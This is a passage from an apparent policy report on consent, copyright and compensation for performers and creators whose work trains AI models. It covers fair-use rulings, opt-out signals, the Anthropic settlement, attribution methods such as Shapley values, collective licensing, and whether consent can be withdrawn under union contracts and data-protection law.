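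Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 comes closer. It requires a company to get a written release before it collects a person's "voiceprint", and lets people sue for at least $1,000 if it does not. This opt-in rule applies when a developer collects data. But a voiceprint has to be something that can identify a person, and a developer could argue that its model learned how English vowels vary and stored nothing that would distinguish one narrator from the rest. A system that builds a separate profile of each speaker would be easier to bring under the act.

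Otherwise the question is one of copyright, because a developer has to copy recordings, scripts or pictures to train on them. The studio usually owns a film's copyright, so if courts decide that training needs permission, the studio can give it without asking the cast, and the actors have only the notice clause. Freelancers who keep their copyright are in a better position, as Linnea Sage was, but the bankruptcy in the Lovo case came before the judge had decided the training claim.

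### Fair use in the courts

A developer that trains without permission relies on fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose.

In the earliest of the main rulings, Ross Intelligence had asked Thomson Reuters for a license to train a legal search tool on its Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters refused, so Ross bought sets of questions and answers that a third party had written from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in each judgment. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) describes how Judge Stephanos Bibas, who had mostly left the dispute for trial in 2023, changed his mind in February 2025 and held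 that the copying was not fair use because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. He noted that Ross's tool was not generative, as it found passages in existing judgments instead of writing new text.

Two California judges then ruled on generative models in the same week of June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's model, Claude, on the authors' books was fair use, and he called it highly transformative. Anthropic could also scan print books that it had bought, but fair use did not excuse downloading more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) puts this distinction in its headline. When the authors complained that Claude would flood the market with rival books, Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. Anthropic later settled with the authors.

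Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with that comparison in Kadrey v. Meta two days later. He reasoned that a model, unlike a schoolchild who learns to write, can produce a limitless supply of competing books, and he thought this "market dilution" would often make unlicensed training unlawful. Meta still won because the thirteen authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of dilution, but Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was legal. Both decisions depended on the facts before each judge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

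The dilution theory probably best describes what working performers fear. A model trained on audiobooks can put thousands of new ones on the market without copying anyone's voice. But the claim would still belong to the owner of the recordings, and a publisher that plans to use synthetic narrators itself has little reason to bring it.

A month earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office had taken a position between those of the two judges. Its report on training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025 and not binding on courts, placed uses on a spectrum. It said that non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the works in its output is likely to be fair, while commercial copying of vast quantities of work to produce material that competes with the originals goes beyond fair use, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted the dilution theory, which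 had little direct support in earlier cases. It also said that making owners opt out contradicts the basic principle that these uses need consent.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, has since sided with Thomson Reuters (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court ruled on 29 September that training is not fair use where a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Read broadly, the ruling would endanger many developers. But Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters and its tool was not generative, and courts in California and New York, where most of the large cases are, need not follow the ruling.

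Whether lost training fees count as harm matters a great deal for consent. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them, because a fee is lost only if the law entitles the owner to one, which is the question the court is trying to answer. The opposing view is that when developers already pay for some data, it is unrealistic to assume that nobody would sell the rest. On that view, every licence a studio grants strengthens the case that other developers should have to pay. The unions will see some of these licences under the 2026 clauses, but the confidentiality agreements may stop them from using that information in court.

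The question was still open as of 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The next big decision is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI. On 29 October the actors', writers', directors' and musicians' unions filed a joint brief supporting the New York Times, arguing that AI companies have trained on their members' scripts, programmes and music without consent.

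### Writing a "reasonably specific description"

If performers did have a right to refuse training, the obvious model for their consent would be the "reasonably specific description" of the intended use that appears throughout the union contracts and the state laws. In an example from the 2025 commercials contract, an advertiser wants to use a replica to show an actress floating through her house, to suggest how light its yogurt is. The description she signs refers to a performance in which her character "floats in order to represent the lightness of advertiser's yogurt". A later commercial in which she rides a magic carpet fits the description, while one in which she meditates on a mountain needs new consent. Anyone who reads the description and watches a commercial can judge whether it is covered.

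Here are three attempts to do the same for a narrator whose recordings will train a speech model:

| Draft description | What it tells her | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "to train a generative AI system" | That training will happen | Every possible output fits it |
| "to train a model that reads users' text aloud in voices that do not resemble Performer" | That the company does not intend to clone her | It allows unlimited work in competition with her |
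| "to train a model for bus announcements and language lessons" | Which jobs the model will do | A general-purpose model has no such list |

The second draft describes only what the outputs will not be, though it is the most tempting of the drafts and a company could honestly sign it. The narrator would be agreeing to audiobooks, political advertisements and telephone scams made by people the company has never met. Under the commercials contract, a description should give a performer the kind of information she would get from a script or storyboard when auditioning, but nobody has written a script for a general-purpose model's outputs.

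The third draft is specific enough, but the developer would have to keep to it for as long as it used the model. If the developer later wanted the model to read novels, it would have to ask all 5,000 narrators for consent again. A narrator's refusal would be hard to honour because her recordings would already have shaped the weights.

A consent document could still specify whether the developer will publish the model's weights, whether users will be able to clone voices, how long the developer will keep the recordings, and whether it may pass them on. The developer knows these things, a narrator could reasonably care about them, and an arbitrator could check them against the developer's records. Although such a document would not tell the narrator what she was helping to make, it would usefully limit how the developer handles her data.

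### Recordings made for training

Consent works much better when a company commissions recordings for training. The company knows who the speaker is, the speaker knows the recordings will train a model, and they can agree on a price beforehand. OpenAI chose the original ChatGPT voices this way, auditioning hundreds of actors and hiring five. Voice actors on SAG-AFTRA's Narrativ marketplace also approve each advertisement before their voice clone reads it.

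These contracts work because the product is a particular voice, so the performer can hear whether the company has kept its word. That check weakens as a company commissions more speakers, and at some point the work becomes routine data collection. Mozilla's Common Voice project has collected speech in more than a hundred languages from volunteers who opted in. It releases the recordings into the public domain, so a volunteer who wants to help software understand Welsh also helps anyone building a commercial speech generator. The volunteers' consent is real, but it is about as broad as the first draft in the table.

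Bev Standing agreed to record her voice for a translation project and Paul Lehrman agreed to record his for "research purposes only", but neither could see what happened to the files afterwards. A contract for training data probably needs a right to inspect the buyer's records more than it needs elaborate wording.

### Opt-in and opt-out

Commissioned speech can supply only part of the training data a general-purpose model needs. Most of its text and pictures come from the web, where the developer has no contract with the authors, so courts and legislators have to decide whether an author's silence counts as consent.

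The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find patterns, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Owners can reserve it for online work by machine-readable means, for example. Research organisations may mine for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

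Courts are still working out what counts as a valid objection to automated copying. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had built a huge public list of captioned images, after it downloaded one of his pictures from an agency whose website prohibited automated copying in ordinary English. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that plain language might be enough, since software can now read it. The appeals court ruled against Kneschke in December 2025 because software could not have understood the objection in 2021, when the copying took place.

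The most common machine-readable signal is robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask named crawlers to stay away. In the United States it has little legal force on its own. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring its file, but Judge Stein ruled in December 2025 that robots.txt does not control access to a site, and compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

The evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. A 2025 Duke University study followed crawlers on the university's websites for 40 days and found that they were less likely to comply as the instructions became stricter. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI scraping that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% to 12.9% between late 2024 and early 2025. TollBit has an interest in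 that finding, but such studies can also miss crawlers that pretend to be ordinary readers, so the true rate of violations may be higher.

Website owners are trying to control AI companies' access to their content. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular training datasets. In a single year, sites had closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one of those datasets, C4, to AI crawlers. Individual artists find it harder to restrict access. A survey of 203 professional artists by Enze Liu and colleagues found strong demand for tools that block AI crawlers, but many artists did not know about them or could not use them because someone else ran the site that showed their work.

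Opt-outs set by website owners protect performers especially poorly, because performers don't control the sites that carry their work. An actor's scenes may be on a studio's site, a streaming service, fan pages and YouTube, none of which he controls. Suppose a narrator's demo reel is on ten websites, and each has an independent 90% chance that its owner has blocked AI crawlers and that the crawlers obey. The chance that every copy stays out of the training data is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. An opt-out attached to the recording itself would cover every copy, but it would need a register and software that recognises the recording.

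Opt-in reverses the burden and is much simpler for performers, who are protected if they do nothing. Creators overwhelmingly prefer it. When the British government proposed an opt-out system, 88% of those who answered its online questionnaire wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, and 3% chose the government's plan. The respondents were self-selected, so these figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But unlike opt-out, opt-in excludes everyone the developer can't find, including the dead whose heirs are unknown and people who would have agreed if asked.

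### Who should have to ask?

Creators have a better argument than the claim in Written By, the WGA's magazine, that generative models are "built on the mass theft of writers' work", which assumes the answer to the legal question. A narrator whose old audiobooks are used to train a model loses the chance to bargain at the one moment when the developer needs her, and then competes with the model for the rest of her career, whereas a narrator who refuses to record an audiobook loses only the fee. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief to Judge Stein that licensing markets for training already exist. If it is right, developers cannot say that asking for permission is impossible.

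Developers answer that getting consent is impossible at the scale they need. If it took one hour of staff time to find and ask the owner of each of the seven million books in Anthropic's pirated library, the job would take about 3,500 working years, and books are a small part of the data. A single book also adds so little to a model that almost none would justify the hour. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training is fair use. The strongest public argument is that a model trained only on licensed material would probably be best on what large publishers own and worst on minority languages and small trades, where rights holders are scattered. Only the richest companies could afford to build such a model.

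Scale is a good reason not to ask millions of people for consent one at a time. It is a much weaker reason not to seek consent in film and television, where a handful of companies control most of the material and one negotiation can cover thousands of hours. It also doesn't justify ignoring people who have already refused. But film and television are also where the owner who gives consent is least likely to be the person on screen, and a copyright ruling against the developers would not change that.

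Both sides of the consent debate can cite the Ross case. Thomson Reuters refused consent, and Ross obtained much of the same material through a third party, which is what creators fear. But Thomson Reuters was also refusing to help a small rival build a cheaper way to search the law, and the judgments themselves belong to the public. A consent rule would give a session singer and a company that dominates its market the same veto.

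## How could people be paid for training data?

The film agreement can price a replica by the days of work it replaces because those days can be estimated from a written scene. If a developer applied the same method to a speech model trained on 5,000 narrators, each narrator's recordings on their own would count as replacing almost no days of work, because the model would have been about the same without them.

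The model as a whole may still replace a lot of human work. Suppose it narrates 10,000 audiobooks a year, and a person would have taken four days over each. That makes 40,000 days, but nothing connects any of them to a particular narrator, and much of the lost work would have gone to people who are not in the training data. The total is also doubtful, because many of those books would never have had a human narrator. The developer could divide the 40,000 days by 5,000 and pay everybody for eight, but a "day" would no longer measure work that anybody did. The closest provision in the performers' contracts is the payment advertisers make to the union's benefit funds when they use a synthetic performer, which also goes to no individual.

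### A flat price per work

The simplest alternative is a fixed sum for each work, and a few prices are public. In 2024 the head of Defined.ai, a company that sells training data, told Reuters that AI companies generally paid $1 to $2 for a picture, $100 to $300 for an hour of film and about a tenth of a cent for a word of text. At that rate, an 80,000-word book would sell for $80. Later that year, authors of selected HarperCollins non-fiction books could choose whether to license them to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher.

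The gap between $80 and $5,000 probably reflects who was selling more than how useful a book is for training a model. Hutiri and colleagues argue that a work's value to people does not track its value as training data. They add that a developer with one good model can use it to generate synthetic text or music to train the next, and may then no longer need the original. An owner who expects to renew a training licence every few years could therefore be disappointed.

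A two-hour film at the top rate earns its owner $600, less than half the $1,283 minimum for one day of a supporting actor's replica.

### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known figure is about $3,000 a book, from the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in 2025. The payment settled piracy claims and is not a price for training, though it is often quoted as one. Judge Alsup had ruled that the training itself was fair use, and according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, he let the case proceed as a class action only over the piracy.

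The settlement amount therefore reflects the risk of a trial. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The minimum for the 482,460 eligible works would have been about $362 million, while Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the theoretical maximum above $70 billion. The parties settled for about four times the minimum.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. She dismissed complaints about its size as "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of a trial, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Claims were filed for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those covered, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that $3,127.28 per work would remain after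 legal fees and costs, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Several appeals followed, including two from law firms seeking a share of the fees.

The administrator scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026. According to the Authors Guild, owners of undisputed works were to get $2,203.56 each, about 70% of the total. The rest depends on Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which was due within 30 days of the company going public in November.

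Equal payments per title still led to disputes. The publisher of a trade book takes half by default if its contract is still in force, which leaves the author about $1,560, slightly more than one day's pay for a film replica. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could collect around $21 million. A book counts only if its copyright was registered in time, which is often the publisher's job. One author complained that her publisher had failed to register three of her books and would now take half the money for the two it did register. Textbooks have no default split, and PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) reports the association's complaint that the dispute process was confusing and favoured publishers.

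### Dividing a pool

A developer could instead divide a fixed sum among the works it trained on. If it put $100 million into a pool for 10 million works, each work would earn $10. An illustrator would need 129 pictures in the data to match one day's pay for a replica, and a novelist with four books would get $40. Paying the day rate for every work would take $12.83 billion, and paying the Anthropic figure would take over $31 billion.

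Equal shares also pay the same for a novel as for a news item. If a million of the works are books of 80,000 words and the other nine million are articles of 1,000 words, a pool that pays by the word would pay about $90 for each book and $1.12 for each article. But paying by the word rewards people for publishing more words, which software now writes for almost nothing.

Music streaming services divide their pools by use, which seems fairer. But a developer typically runs the whole dataset through the model in much the same way, so training doesn't use some works more than others. Use therefore has to be measured at generation. When a fan asks for a remix of a particular song, the company can log the request and pay for it, but when somebody asks a general-purpose model for a cover letter, there is no specific work to log.

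### Paying by measured influence

In principle, a developer could measure how much each work improved the model. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together. For a person *i* in a group *N* of *n* people, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

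*S* is any group that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is what that group would earn on its own. The term in brackets is what *i* adds by joining *S*. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly the members of *S* join before *i* if everybody joins in random order. A person's share is therefore the average of what they add over all possible orders.

Suppose a speech model is trained on recordings by three narrators. Ana and Ben sound alike and read English, and Cleo reads Welsh. The model would earn $60,000 a year with only Ana or only Ben, and $30,000 with only Cleo. It would earn $66,000 with Ana and Ben together, since the second English voice adds little. Cleo adds $30,000 to any group, so the model would earn $96,000 with all three.

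| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | $6,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | $6,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | $6,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$33,000** | **$33,000** | **$30,000** |

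The shares add up to $96,000. A cruder rule would pay each person the value the model would lose without them. Ana and Ben would then get $6,000 each, because either can replace the other, and the developer would keep $54,000 that no narrator could claim. A single narrator among 5,000 has the same problem, and the Shapley value partly solves it. Her payment would still be small if the other 4,999 sound much like her, because they would all split roughly what one of them would have earned.

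The formula requires the value of every possible group. Three narrators form eight groups, counting the empty one. Ten million works form 2 to the power of ten million groups, a number with about three million digits. Each group would need its own trained model, so researchers estimate the result instead of calculating it exactly.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how a model's answer would change if a given passage had counted slightly more in training. They did this without retraining, for models of up to 52 billion weights. For the questions they tested, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total influence. Influence was strongly concentrated, but about half or more of it was still spread thinly over the other passages, and the most influential 1%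 changed with the question.

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Jiachen Wang and colleagues approximated Shapley values while training a small language model, with little extra computation. They found that about 16% of the data had negative value, meaning that it made the model worse. A pool that divides money strictly by influence would need a rule for the people who contributed such data.

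Paying people according to how much their writing influenced a model raises a fairness problem. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) traced facts in a model with eight billion weights. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the influence method was better at finding the passages that moved the model towards it, which were often different. A historian who sees her discovery in a chatbot's answer might therefore get nothing, while the money goes to somebody who wrote about a neighbouring subject. She would have a hard time believing that measurement, even if it were correct.

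Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation, because the direct test is to retrain the model without certain works and compare the results. *MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, introduced a more exact method that predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly for small models and for the fine-tuning of a medium-sized one, but examining a single output took about as much computation as training. Attribution looks good enough to divide part of a pool among large groups, such as publishers or record labels. Using it to set one freelancer's annual cheque is much harder to defend, particularly when the developer holds the data and runs the calculation.

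### What the record companies sold

The large record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies a few weeks later. The settlements came with licences, and none of the companies published a price.

Suno released new models on 9 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reports that Suno will retire all its earlier models, as it had agreed with Warner. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) names Believe, a distributor for independent artists, as a third partner.

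Under the Warner deal, artists and songwriters decide whether users may generate music with their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. This choice covers outputs, where the public might recognise the artist. Warner owns most of the recordings, and the promise does not obviously give each singer a say over training on them. Film has the same division, with the performer controlling the replica and the studio controlling the footage.

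Universal's agreement with the voice company ElevenLabs seems to give artists more. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reports that the companies' new service for fans will draw only on music by Universal artists who opt in. ElevenLabs (2026) says the service will offer remixes, mashups, new interpretations of tracks and "personalized vocal experiences". Each remix starts from a particular song, so the company can count uses and pay for them. Universal has promised that artists will be "fairly compensated", a term as vague as "any project" in a replica clause. How much of the fee reaches a singer depends on her contract with the label.

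### Who bargains for people without a union?

Film actors have a day rate partly because their union, SAG-AFTRA, can call a strike. Most people whose work trains models have no such union. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 of them: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven software developers. Eight were freelancers and twelve were employees, and very few belonged to a union.

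All 20 wanted payment if a company trained AI on their work. Many of the employees thought their salary was enough while they had the job, but wanted more if the company kept using the work after they left. Almost all wanted the company to ask first, except employees who felt their employer already owned their work. Several doubted that they could refuse. Opinions also depended on the type of work. One designer didn't mind a company training AI on product graphics but would have been furious if it used personal projects.

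Credit was the least popular of the three. Some interviewees wanted it, while others thought that they weren't famous enough for it to matter or that the credit belonged to their employer. A few wanted their names kept off because they had no control over what users might make. One designer worried about a far-right group generating images with a model trained on his work. A credit is part of the reward in film, but being credited for training data can feel more like being held partly responsible for what users make.

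The sample was small and young, with an average age of about 29, and included no actors or musicians. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and Fiverr. Almost all the interviewees thought AI could not yet replace them, and some had made their consent depend on that judgement, which quickly became dated. One developer was comfortable with training only because the tools were still weak. Kyi and colleagues conclude that companies should ask for consent again as the technology improves, and suggest collective consent through bodies such as Europe's works councils, which represent a firm's staff.

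American competition law treats freelancers as separate businesses, so a group of illustrators who agree on a minimum price for AI training on their work could be accused of price-fixing. The European Commission relaxed its approach in 2022 with guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain together. In the United States, a trade association such as the Authors Guild can advise its members and lobby, but it can't negotiate their rates as a union does.

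In the Anthropic case, three authors and their lawyers bargained on behalf of the owners of nearly half a million books. The lawyers received about $101.6 million, or about 6.8% of the fund, which is not far from an agent's commission. Class members could object or opt out, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits. But a class action works only after someone has probably broken the law, and it resolves claims over past use without setting rates for future use.

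### Collective licensing

Under collective licensing, one organization grants permission and collects money for many rights holders. Songwriters have done this for over a century, because a composer can't negotiate with every café that plays her song. The two largest such organizations in the United States, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under court orders since 1941. These orders let a judge set the fee when the organization and a music user can't agree. This supervision is a large part of why competing songwriters are allowed to license their music together.

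STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, extended the method to AI in September 2025 with a licence that lets companies train on its members' songs. Licensees pay fees and a share of revenue. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. The licence also requires technology from an outside company, Sureel, to trace which songs influenced an output, so the developer does not judge this itself. Given the research on attribution, the tracing may not be accurate enough to divide royalties. GEMA, the German society, proposed a simpler formula in 2024, under which the provider of a music generator would pay 30% of its net income. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was preparing a training licence for books and other published text.

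Collecting societies cost money to run, and large music societies commonly keep 10% to 15% of what they collect. Administrative costs matter most when payments are small. The Anthropic settlement set aside $18.2 million for administration, or about $41 for each claimed work. That is tolerable on a payment of $3,127, but it is four times as much as a $10 payment. A society with its members' bank details on file would be much cheaper per work, but it would probably still have to let payments for many works add up before paying a member, and people with only one or two works might wait for years.

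Songwriters' societies also don't represent the singers. A generator that trains on records would also need permission for the recordings, which usually belong to labels. American law already addresses this problem in digital radio. Satellite and internet stations pay a set royalty for recordings to SoundExchange. By statute, half goes to the copyright owner, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to a fund for session musicians and backing singers. Performers get their share even if they signed away the recording. A similar split for training would do more for actors and narrators than any of the 2026 notice clauses, but it would need an act of Congress and, before that, a rule that training requires permission at all.

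A voluntary society can license only its own members' work, so a developer that pays STIM still has no permission from creators who never joined. The Nordic countries deal with this through extended collective licensing, in which the law lets a society that represents enough of a trade license non-members' work too. Non-members can claim payment or opt out. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows other member states to adopt similar schemes. Spain's government drafted one for AI training in 2024 and withdrew it early the next year, after many creators objected that it would sell their work without asking them.

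Their objection has force, because extended licensing is an opt-out system. But it can pay people who stay silent, provided somebody looks for them and holds their money in the meantime. Under the Anthropic settlement, by contrast, owners who cannot be reached after reasonable efforts are treated as having forfeited their share, and the money for unclaimed works goes to the claimants. Redistributing the money for the 41,970 unclaimed works raised the payment on every other book by about $272.

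## Can consent be withdrawn after a model is trained?

When Gayanne Potter asked ScotRail to remove the train announcer made from her voice, she could have been asking it to withdraw four different things: her recordings, the synthetic voice built from them, any larger speech model that the supplier, ReadSpeaker, might have trained partly on them, and the announcements passengers were already hearing. A company can delete a recording quickly, but removing one person's influence from a model trained on thousands of people may require retraining it, and nobody can take back an announcement that has already played. The law also treats the four differently, and its strongest rights don't always apply to the things that are easiest to remove.

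### How consent ends under the actors' contracts

The replica rules in the 2023 film agreement give a performer no right to withdraw consent. An actor who agrees in March that the studio may use his replica for a fall from a bridge can't change his mind in June when he sees a rough cut. The agreement sets no time limit on consent either, so his apparently remains valid even if the film stalls for six years.

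An actor's consent to the use of a scan is limited to one production. SAG-AFTRA told members that they grant consent "on a per project basis at the time of use", so the studio keeps the scan after the film is finished but has to ask again before using it in another. Refusing at that point has much the same effect as withdrawing consent, and the actor doesn't need to give a reason or prove that anybody broke a rule.

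Under the exception for trilogies and other identified sets of films, the consent a living actor gives at the start counts only for the later films that employ him, so he can keep his replica out of the third film by turning down the job. Oddly, if he dies after the second, that consent becomes usable without any new employment, and his family has no say.

Under the film agreement, whatever a performer agreed to in life also remains valid after death "unless explicitly limited otherwise". Some members asked why consent shouldn't expire at death. SAG-AFTRA answered that the law does very little to protect a dead person's likeness in creative works, and that the deal adds protection. The deal does add protection for new uses, since the studio must now ask the performer's representative, or the union if it can't find one. But this doesn't explain why old consents should survive, a rule that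 mainly helps studios. Still, there is a decent argument for the rule, because heirs could otherwise hold up a half-finished film.

An actor can avoid this with one sentence in the contract, if the studio accepts it. Under the 2025 commercials contract, the performer must set the limit when consenting or get the producer to agree to it later, so an actress who first thinks about the question when she falls ill would need the producer's cooperation. The film agreement doesn't specify when an actor must set the limit, so the actor's estate could at least argue that a later letter was enough.

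### Strikes

A strike is the closest performers come to withdrawing consent, though only the union can call one and the consent takes effect again when it ends. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA conceded that producers could keep using a replica during a strike to the extent the performer had consented beforehand. The 2026 film agreement limits the use of replicas during a strike, which removes most of that permission. The commercials contract more simply suspends every consent to new replica performances until the strike ends.

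Video-game actors negotiated their contract while on strike. The interim agreement that SAG-AFTRA offered to individual companies treated consent as "suspended for the duration of any strike". The contract that members ratified in July 2025 lets performers suspend consent to generating new material during a strike, according to TRT World. It runs until 31 October 2028, so nobody has yet had to use the clause.

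The employers' last offer before the deal shows where such a rule gets difficult. The offer, reproduced in SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), would have suspended consent automatically for struck games and allowed performers to suspend it for other games by written notice. But it exempted both lines the company had already generated and cloned voices already built into a game to speak live. The first exemption is hard to object to, since those lines are finished work. The second would have let a released game keep generating new dialogue in an actor's voice while the actor was on strike, even though a strike is supposed to stop new performances.

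### Deleting a scan or a voice clone

Film actors still can't make a studio destroy a scan. According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, the 2026 rules on security and transfer make it safer to keep a replica but set no date for deleting it.

Advertisers' contract with SAG-AFTRA limits how long they can use a performer's replica. Suppose an advertiser begins filming an actress for a yogurt commercial on 1 June 2026 and makes a replica of her. The maximum period of use starts ten business days later and lasts 24 months, so it ends in mid-June 2028. If she agreed to further commercials for the same product line, the advertiser must start producing them before then. A commercial begun in May 2028 may run for at least six months, so the replica could stay in use until about the end of that year. The advertiser must then delete every copy and certify to her in writing, within 90 days,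 that it has done so. If the advertiser never uses the replica, it may keep it for 24 months from her consent, or longer if she agrees.

The performer doesn't have to do anything to trigger the deletion, so it is more useful to her than a right to withdraw, which she would have to remember and might have to fight over. But she has to trust the advertiser that the deletion happened.

Outside the contracts, American law gives most people little power over a stored recording. An exception is Illinois's biometric privacy act, which requires a company to destroy a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. However, a plain audio recording is not a voiceprint, so the act may require a company to delete the voiceprint but allow it to keep the recording.

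The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes much further. It lets a person withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful, but the person can then require the company to erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them.

The regulation also lets a company use personal data when it needs the data to perform a contract with the person concerned. A voice actor who sells recordings has such a contract, so he may be unable to withdraw, unlike a volunteer who gave her voice to a research project for free. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, so ReadSpeaker's reliance on its contract with Potter could matter under data protection law as well as contract law. However, the contract ground covers only what the contract really requires,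 which would not include training an unrelated product.

The GDPR clearly covers voice clones. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted an opinion on AI models at Ireland's request. One of its examples of a model that cannot count as anonymous is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. Where the right to erasure applies, it should therefore cover the clone as well as the recordings. Deleting the clone is technically easy, because it is usually a separate file.

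### Does a general-purpose model contain the person?

Under European law, the first question about a model trained on many people's data is whether it still holds personal data. Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores none, because it keeps only statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, people could exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

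The Board rejected this as a general rule. In its view, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document why its model meets this standard. If the model meets it, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, even if the developer collected the training data unlawfully. If it doesn't, regulators can impose fines or restrictions and, in serious cases, order the developer to erase the training data or the model.

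This test protects people from exposure better than it protects them from competition. For example, a speech model that has learned from 5,000 narrators and can't reproduce any of their recordings may well be anonymous. If it is, a narrator who withdraws consent has no claim over it, however much work she loses to it.

Courts have reached mixed results on similar questions in copyright cases. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, since its weights stored none of them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because they could reproduce the lyrics on simple requests. The models behaved differently, so the rulings may conflict less than they seem to.

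The EU has since put more weight on objecting before training. In May 2025 a Cologne appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of its adult users. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, which is a legal ground for using personal data without consent, and noted that users could object in advance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI developers can rely on this ground and to give people an unconditional right to object. An objection keeps someone's data out of future training, but the proposal doesn't require developers to retrain existing models.

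California has moved partway toward the Board's position. Since January 2025, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. But the state's right to deletion covers only information a business collected from the person, so it helps little if a developer took her audiobooks from someone else's website.

### American orders to delete models

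The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has made companies destroy models, but for a different reason. According to the FTC, Everalbum launched a face-recognition feature in its photo-storage app, Ever, in February 2017 and turned it on by default. In July 2018 the company began telling users that it would not apply the feature unless they chose it, but the feature was still on automatically for most of them. Everalbum used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to other businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

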